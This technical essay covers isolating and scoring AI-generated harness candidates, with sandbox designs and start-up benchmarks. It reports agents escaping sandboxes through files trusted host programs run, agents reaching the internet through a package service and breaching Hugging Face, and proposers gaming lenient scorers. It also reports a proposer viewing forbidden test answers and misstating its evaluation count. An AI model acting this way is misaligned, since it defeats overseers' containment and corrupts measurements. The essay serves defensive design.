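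JSON avoids the problem because it can represent only text, numbers, lists and a few other simple types. It requires some extra code to convert a candidate's objects into these types and back, but that seems like little work for a harness that returns labels or text.

### Grading without importing the candidate

If the candidate's answers are plain data, the scorer never has to import the candidate. The host can collect the answers, close the candidate's sandbox and start the scorer in a second sandbox with the hidden answers. The scorer needs no network and usually no key, and it sends back only a score. Sandboxing it is still worthwhile, because it may pass the candidate's answers to large programs that have bugs.

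This is harder if the answer is itself a program. When Ganesan's scorer trains a model from a proposer's code, grading has to run untrusted code. The host can split the work again by running the submitted program in one sandbox and the comparison in another. The program receives an input and returns an output, and only the comparison sandbox has the correct result. Tests that call a program's internal functions don't fit this arrangement easily, so benchmark designers may have to rewrite them as tests of inputs and outputs.

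Separate scoring protects a grade from tampering but can't correct a mistake in the scorer. In one of Ganesan's runs, an agent setting up a search for sorting networks with fewer comparisons reversed the score range by mistake, so a network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0 while the record of 180 scored 0.455. The system had validated the scorer on known cases, and a second agent had tried to fool it with 23 invalid solutions, but neither check tested whether better solutions got higher scores. No candidate beat the record, so the mistake didn't affect the outcome.

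### The Infinity Machine as a worked design

The Infinity Machine combines most of these measures in a system that may also change parts of itself. Ganesan, an independent researcher, described it in October 2026 in a paper that has not been peer reviewed. He had used it on fourteen problems, at a model cost of about $180. The evidence comes from one operator, with no repeated runs for comparison.

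The system has two parts. The genome contains what the agents may change, such as prompts, tools and the instructions for proposing changes. The core contains the scorers, the hidden data, the budget and the archive of earlier versions. Ganesan calls the core a kernel, but it is unrelated to the operating system's kernel. Any file an agent might legitimately want to change goes into the genome, and any file that would let it change its own grade stays in the core.

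Agents run in fresh sandboxes, which are Docker containers or run on a cloud service. The network is off by default and the root file system is read-only. The system never mounts the core's code, the hidden data, the scorers or any credentials in these sandboxes, and it scores solutions in a separate one.

A change to the genome goes through these steps:

1. A meta agent reads the records of recent runs and proposes one limited edit, with the evidence for it and a prediction of what it will improve.
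2. The core checks the files. The edit may change at most 12 files, all of them in the genome, and every file of the core must be byte-identical to the original.
3. The core tests the new version on two sets of tasks, one of which is held out.
4. It accepts the version if neither score falls by more than 0.03 and the cost is at most 1.5 times the old one. If the gain exceeds 0.3, a person has to review the change first, since such a jump may be too good to be true.
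5. The archive keeps the old version, so the operator can return to it.

A byte comparison would reject even a corrected spelling mistake in a comment. But it requires no judgement about which changes are harmless, and a program can make it without running the edited code.

The design protects the core's functions in memory by running the core outside the sandboxes and keeping the genome inside them. Identical files on disk don't provide this protection.

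So far, the acceptance test has judged only one change that the system derived from its own experience: four pieces of advice for future runs. The advice raised the score on one set of tasks from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the other at 1.000, but it doubled the cost, so the core rejected it. All the discoveries Ganesan reports came from the original genome. The test apparently works as intended, but what an accepted change does later is still unknown. Ganesan saw no attempts to read hidden data or leave a sandbox, but he didn't search the traces systematically for them. Proposers did exploit lenient scorers.

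### Files that outside programs read

Files are harder to control than messages, because programs other than the scorer may read them. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), published in July by the security company Pillar Security, reports that agents in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity could get around their sandboxes, mostly by writing files that trusted programs outside later ran or relied on. Fadilpašić (2026) covered the research for TechRadar in *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes*. The developers fixed most of the flaws, but Google downgraded the two in Antigravity, as The Next Web also reports in *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

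These products are especially exposed because a coding agent has to write in the project folder, which the user's editor and other tools also use. A harness candidate doesn't need a shared folder. The host can accept answers only as messages, or it can copy a few named files of a known type into a directory that no other program watches. It should refuse symbolic links, because a link could lead the scorer to one of the host's own files, even the file with the correct answers.

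A researcher who wants to know why a candidate failed may open its whole output folder in a code editor, and some editors run programs from the folders they open. A plain text viewer is safer. Cohen and colleagues recommend asking which programs on the host trust the files that an agent can write, and this question is also useful for a search loop.

### Network allowlists

If a candidate needs the network, the usual compromise is an allowlist, a list of servers it may contact. Tuttle recommends changing the list as the work proceeds, for example by allowing a package server during setup and removing it before any generated code runs.

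An allowlist controls which servers the code can contact directly, but not what those servers do next. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation got online in July 2026 through an internal package service that had internet access for downloading software, then broke into Hugging Face's systems. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that blocking direct internet access isn't enough if the code can reach shared services that offer an indirect path.

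Vercel's allowlist has a related weakness. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reported in October that the security company AIR had found a way for data to reach a forbidden server through an approved one. AIR has no evidence that anyone has exploited the flaw, and it says Vercel still needs time to develop a patch.

GitLab (2026) points out that any system that runs code behind such a list, including the servers many companies use to test their software, has the same structure as OpenAI's. OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, and it is isolating, restricting or replacing the services this code can reach.

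A search like Meta-Harness can often do without an allowlist, because no candidate needs a package service if the image already contains the libraries. Candidates can still reach the model broker, and a bug in it could have similar consequences. But a broker that accepts only a prompt and writes the rest of the request itself is much smaller than a package server, and the host can let it contact only the model provider.

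### Promotion of an accepted candidate

The obvious way to use the winning module from a search is to import it into the program that serves real users, but this recreates the original problem. The module's top-level statements then run in a trusted process that has a real key and real data.

Good behavior during the search is limited evidence that a candidate is safe to run outside the sandbox, where the environment is different. For example, a candidate might clear an old cache in the user's home directory if it finds one. The sandbox has no home directories, so the cleanup command never ran during the evaluation. If that command contains a mistake, it may delete something valuable the first time the candidate runs outside. A hostile candidate could deliberately check for such differences.

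| Option | Main cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the winner in its sandbox | Someone has to maintain the broker and extend it for each new need | A flaw in the sandbox or the broker |
| Review the code, then load it | A person's time for every accepted version | The reviewer misses something, or a library changes later |
| Rewrite the idea by hand | More time, and a new evaluation | Ordinary programming mistakes |
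| Let the search change only prompts and settings | The search can't find improvements that need new code | A new prompt leads the model to request harmful actions |
| Load the winner automatically if it passes the tests | Almost nothing | Anything that the tests didn't reveal |

The Infinity Machine keeps its genome in sandboxes even after acceptance. This is probably the best default for an agent harness. A message to a broker takes far less time than a typical model call, so users would hardly notice the delay. Sandboxing is less attractive for code that has to exchange large amounts of data with the main program.

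Human review is more realistic after the search than during it, because a person has to read only the winning program. The reviewer should record a checksum of the file and pin the versions of its libraries, so that the host later loads exactly the code they approved. But in a system that improves itself continually, every accepted version needs a new review, and the time this takes soon limits how fast the system can improve.

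Rewriting by hand suits small discoveries. A programmer could add Meta-Harness's opening shell command for TerminalBench-2 to an existing agent in an afternoon. The new version needs its own evaluation, because the original score may have depended on details the programmer left out.

Automatic loading is still risky in a system that can return to an earlier version, as the Infinity Machine can, because a rollback restores only the system's own files. It doesn't undo the harm if an accepted candidate has already sent a key to another server or deleted a customer's data.

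## Careless or hostile code, and the cost of stronger isolation

A process sandbox and a microVM would both stop `default_city` from deleting a directory in the user's home folder. The microVM is worth the extra trouble only if a candidate might also attack the kernel. The choice therefore depends on what kind of code a proposer is likely to write and how much overhead the microVM adds. There are decent measurements of the overhead but little evidence about what proposers write.

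### The case for expecting mistakes

A proposer's task is to raise a score, and deleting the user's files doesn't raise it. Most candidates that fail do so for ordinary reasons. In Mukherjee and Tanjim's search, about 70% of proposals dropped out because they broke a rule, crashed or scored badly.

Ganesan classifies all 104 recorded proposer runs from the fourteen problems in his main experiments. In 58 of them, the new solution scored the same as the starting solution, and at least ten of those runs returned the old solution essentially unchanged. Another 39 runs improved the score and two lowered it. The remaining five produced nothing valid, four because the cloud account had reached its spending limit and one because the agent had used up its allowed steps.

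Several of these agents also reported faults in Ganesan's set-up when they could have kept quiet. Two found that a checking program crashed because somebody had forgotten to fill in its placeholders, and they reported both the crash and their workaround.

If this is typical, a search mainly needs protection from clumsy code. A process sandbox provides that, and so would a carefully configured container.

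### The case for expecting hostility

A search keeps candidates that score well, regardless of why they do. If a bug in one candidate happens to inflate its score, the loop keeps that candidate, the proposer reads it, and later candidates repeat the bug. The search has then selected for code that breaks the measurement, even though nobody intended any harm.

A proposer's good intentions also don't protect the host from planted instructions or from an altered package such as LiteLLM's.

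More capable models may shift the balance. On its engineering blog, Anthropic writes that less capable models make more obvious errors, while more capable ones are better at finding unexpected ways to reach a goal, often around restrictions nobody thought to write down. It has seen Claude models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to complete a task.

Neither "careless" nor "hostile" describes that behavior well. The code wasn't meant to cause harm, but the sandbox had to withstand the same thing as in an attack. The choice of boundary depends less on the intent behind the code than on whether the code tries another route when blocked.

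### Four gamed scorers

Ganesan's proposers exploited lenient scorers four times, usually within one iteration. In a contest to build the smallest neural network that can add two ten-digit numbers, a proposer took two and a half minutes to produce a network that appeared to need only one parameter. Under stricter counting, the best network had five. Another case concerned a quantum code. The other two came from a search for planets, where proposers exploited the original scorer and then the repaired one. Of the 39 runs that improved their score, eight owed some or all of the gain to a scorer that Ganesan later fixed.

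In two of the four cases, the agents had described the exploit in their reports before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. He calls reading their notebooks "a cheap detector", which seems right, but it works only if agents disclose their exploits.

Gaming a scorer is different from attacking a host. These proposers submitted the kind of solutions they were supposed to, and the scorer rated them too highly. None had to escape a sandbox, so the scores would have been just as inflated in a microVM. According to Ganesan, the remedy was to use hidden test data and to try to fool the scorer before the search began.

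The incidents weaken the argument that a proposer has no reason to misbehave. If a candidate can reach the hidden answers or the scorer's files, the same pursuit of a high score gives the proposer a reason to read or change them. The incidents provide little evidence about whether a proposer would attack a kernel to reach them.

Ganesan noticed no escape attempts in his 104 runs. Even if a systematic check had confirmed that there were none, the true rate could still be nearly 3% per run, at 95% confidence and assuming the runs were independent. At that rate, a search with 60 candidates would have about a four in five chance of containing at least one attempt. Nothing suggests that the rate is so high, but 104 runs are too few to rule it out.

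### VeRO's unrestricted run

Ursekar and colleagues tested what happens without the safeguards of their VeRO system (Appendix A.5). They gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.5, a copy of an agent that answers difficult science questions and asked it to improve the agent's score. The data were 98 training questions and 100 test questions. They instructed Claude Code in writing not to look at the test questions or their answers, not to change the evaluation code, and to run no more than eight evaluations on the training set. Nothing enforced these rules, and Claude Code had an unrestricted command line.

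Afterwards another model, GPT-5.4, read all 258 of the proposer's messages and flagged ten. It flagged four because the proposer had displayed test questions with their correct answers, the first time while checking the structure of the dataset. The other six concerned the evaluation budget. The proposer had run nine training evaluations by its own count, but wrote that this was within the limit because one version appeared twice.

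Ursekar and colleagues overstate the case by describing these as ten distinct violations. All six budget flags refer to the same overrun, which the proposer kept mentioning in later messages. Of the four flags for test data, one marks a command and another marks that command's output.

The instructions were also inconsistent. The proposer was told to evaluate only on training and validation data, but then to begin with the test set, and the dataset had no validation set. This might excuse some confusion about the budget, but it doesn't excuse looking at the answers, which the rules clearly prohibited.

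The run shows that a capable proposer can contaminate the evaluation by breaking a written rule, even without any sign of malice. A single run can't show how often this happens. The judge looked only for breaches of the experiment's rules, so the result isn't evidence for or against damage to the host.

### Measured start-up times

Stronger isolation takes longer to start, and the published tests use very different computers.

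Wang and Zheng measured their process sandbox, Sandlock, in May 2026 on a workstation with a six-core AMD Ryzen 5 5500U and 8 GB of memory. Running a trivial command in Sandlock took about 6 milliseconds, of which the sandbox added about 5. Docker took about 0.26 seconds on the same machine, roughly 44 times as long.

*Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reports that restoring a saved gVisor sandbox takes 0.32 seconds plus about 3 milliseconds for each megabyte of saved memory, on a server with two 48-core AMD EPYC 7552 processors and a terabyte of memory.

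The figures for microVMs are less direct. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a system that gives every job its own Firecracker virtual machine, cites boot times in the low hundreds of milliseconds from Firecracker's original paper. Wang and Zheng list about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker but didn't benchmark it. *SpecBox* (2026) notes that starting from a snapshot cuts boot time to milliseconds, although connecting the environment and the agent's tools still takes time.

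The software loaded into a sandbox can add more to startup time than the sandbox itself. Sivaraman and colleagues imported the large libraries pandas, PyTorch and NLTK separately, and each took 1.0 to 2.8 seconds with bytecode already compiled and 2.7 to 7.3 seconds without it. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) reports that it took 12.3 seconds to launch a fresh Docker container with a complete web application for agents to practise on.

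### The arithmetic for one search

Meta-Harness evaluates about 60 candidates in a typical run. Suppose each one has to solve 50 tasks, which is realistic because *HERO* (2026) gave its own Meta-Harness runs 50 or 100 examples, depending on the benchmark. The search then needs 3,000 sandbox starts if every task gets a new sandbox, or 60 if each candidate uses one sandbox for all its tasks.

| What has to start | Time per start | 3,000 starts | 60 starts |
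|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox (Sandlock) | 0.005 s | 15 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
| Docker container | 0.26 s | 13 minutes | 16 seconds |
| gVisor sandbox, restored from a snapshot | 0.32 s | 16 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Firecracker microVM | 0.1 to 0.3 s | 5 to 15 minutes | 6 to 18 seconds |
| One large Python library | 1.0 to 2.8 s | 50 to 140 minutes | 1 to 3 minutes |
| Docker container with a web application | 12.3 s | 10 hours | 12 minutes |

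These totals assume one start after another. If the host runs ten evaluations at once, the waiting time falls to about a tenth.

The table suggests that containers, gVisor and microVMs each add roughly a quarter of an hour in this example, while a process sandbox adds almost no time. It doesn't show that microVMs start faster than Docker containers, because the Firecracker figures cover booting a small virtual machine, whereas the Docker figure covers a whole command on a slower computer.

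Whether a quarter of an hour matters depends on how long the model calls take. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes agents in healthcare, gives 0.5 to 3 seconds for one model reply. If a text-classification harness makes one call per task, its 3,000 calls take between 25 minutes and two and a half hours. Thirteen minutes of Docker starts would then add a noticeable 9% to 52%.

For coding agents, the same thirteen minutes of Docker starts add about 1% at most to the time needed for 3,000 tasks. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) measured averages of 21.5 to 95.4 seconds per task on three coding benchmarks, with 39% of the time going to local commands and most of the rest to the model. At that speed, 3,000 tasks take between 18 and 80 hours.

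Start-up isn't always such a small share of the total time. *AgentCgroup* (2026) examined 144 coding tasks with a median length of 8.1 minutes and found that starting the container and the agent took 31 to 48% of the total, or at least two and a half minutes for a task of median length. Some of that time is spent starting the agent and would remain without a container. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) also found that work other than model calls took most of the time in five of ten applications. A team should therefore time its own candidates before deciding whether isolation is too slow.

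### Cheaper starts with the same boundary

The simplest way to avoid most of this overhead without weakening the boundary is to start one sandbox per candidate. This also suits some harnesses better. In the text-classification experiment by Lee and colleagues, a harness gets labelled examples one at a time and updates its memory after each, so a fresh sandbox for every example would erase that memory. But a sandbox that persists also lets the candidate store hidden test questions.

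If every task needs a fresh start, the host can load the libraries once and copy the result. Sivaraman and colleagues save a sandbox's memory after the imports, then start each run from that copy. This took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds for the three libraries mentioned above, and it saves more time on imports than gVisor takes to start. Sandlock similarly forks confined workers from a prepared process, and it created 1,000 of them in about half a second.

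A saved sandbox can change a candidate's behavior. Some libraries modify other modules when Python imports them. If the saved sandbox already contains such a library, a candidate runs with the modified modules even if it never imports the library. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest leaving these libraries out of the saved sandbox and importing them only when a candidate needs them.

Downloads also add avoidable delay. In one of their tests, a container image that wasn't yet on the machine took 17.4 seconds to become usable, and 15 of those went to downloading and unpacking a single layer. *CUA-Sandbox* lets copies of its web application share unchanged data instead of duplicating it for each launch, which cuts the start time from 12.3 to 1.7 seconds and the storage per environment from 6.6 gigabytes to 12.5 megabytes.

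### Memory and running speed

Memory limits how many candidates can run at once. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (January 2026), each container used about 50 megabytes when idle and 200 at its peak, and 512 containers took up 5% of a server's two terabytes of memory. At peak use, 40 containers would fill the memory of a laptop with 8 gigabytes.

A microVM also needs memory for its own kernel. *TenonAgent* (2026) ran Firecracker microVMs with 8, 12 and 16 gigabytes available. When the host started them as requests came in, only 20 to 70% of attempts succeeded, because the machine ran out of memory. *TenonAgent* avoids this by taking memory back from microVMs that are waiting for a model's reply. A search can also limit how many microVMs run at once. It should still record memory failures separately from wrong answers, or a good candidate could get a zero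 because other candidates used too much memory.

Once the code is running, the differences in speed are mostly small for agents. Wang and Zheng tested Redis, a fast in-memory database, and found no measurable slowdown under Sandlock, while under Docker it ran at about 76% of its normal speed. Sandlock adds about 35 microseconds when its supervisor has to approve each network message, which is negligible next to a model call. *Caging the Agents* reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection and makes sequential file reads 20 to 40% slower. The slower reads might be noticeable in a harness that searches a large collection of documents.

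The larger drawback of a microVM may be the work of setting it up. It needs hardware virtualization, which many rented servers don't offer, and somebody has to build and update the guest system. A researcher on a shared cluster may not have permission to run one. These difficulties are a better reason to accept a process sandbox than the fifteen minutes in the table.

### A strength scale from 0 to 4

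In an opinion piece for TechRadar, the chief executive of the software company Coder argues that there is now a way to compare sandboxes precisely. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring* relies on a scheme that a developer published in March 2026. The original announcement, georgebuilds' *The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy*, divides a sandbox into seven layers, including compute isolation, files, network and credentials. Each layer gets its own strength score:

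- 0 means no protection.
- 1 means that the protection depends on cooperation, so the code inside can ignore it.
- 2 means that software outside the code's control enforces the rule, but an operator could reconfigure it.
- 3 means that the kernel enforces the rule and the code can't undo it.
- 4 means that the thing to protect doesn't exist inside the sandbox.

This scale gives a sensible order for some of the places where a search could stop a candidate. A hook inside the candidate gets a 1, a process under Landlock and seccomp gets a 3, and a microVM gets a 4. But an ordinary container also gets a 3, so the scale is no use for choosing between a container and a process sandbox. Restrictions in the language vary too much to share one score. A reduced set of Python functions deserves a 1 or a 2, while an interpreter that has no way to open a file would get a 4 for files. gVisor is hard to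 place because the Sentry is ordinary software, which suggests a 2, yet it shields the host's kernel better than a container, which gets a 3.

The scale also doesn't account for timing. Because the kernel enforces Landlock rules, they would get a 3 even if they took effect after the import, when the candidate had already deleted the directory.

The scheme works better when each layer gets a separate score, as georgebuilds intended. E2B, a commercial sandbox built on Firecracker, gets a 4 for compute isolation but a 1 for credentials, because the code inside can read keys from environment variables. A single score for E2B would hide this credential weakness, which is the one that matters most in a harness search.

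To score a combination of products, georgebuilds takes the highest score at each layer. This is reasonable if the products isolate the same code. It would be misleading for a search that runs its proposer under Claude Code's sandbox and its candidates in an unprotected process, because the sandbox that earns the high scores doesn't restrict the candidates.

The thresholds may also be too lenient. TechRadar says the scheme treats data theft as addressed if files, network and credentials all score at least 2. The same article gives a 2 to the network boundary that failed in OpenAI's July incident. Nearly all the product scores come from documentation rather than tests, and georgebuilds marks the first version as pending community review. For now, the scores are more useful as a list of questions to ask about a sandbox than as a measure of how well it would contain code.
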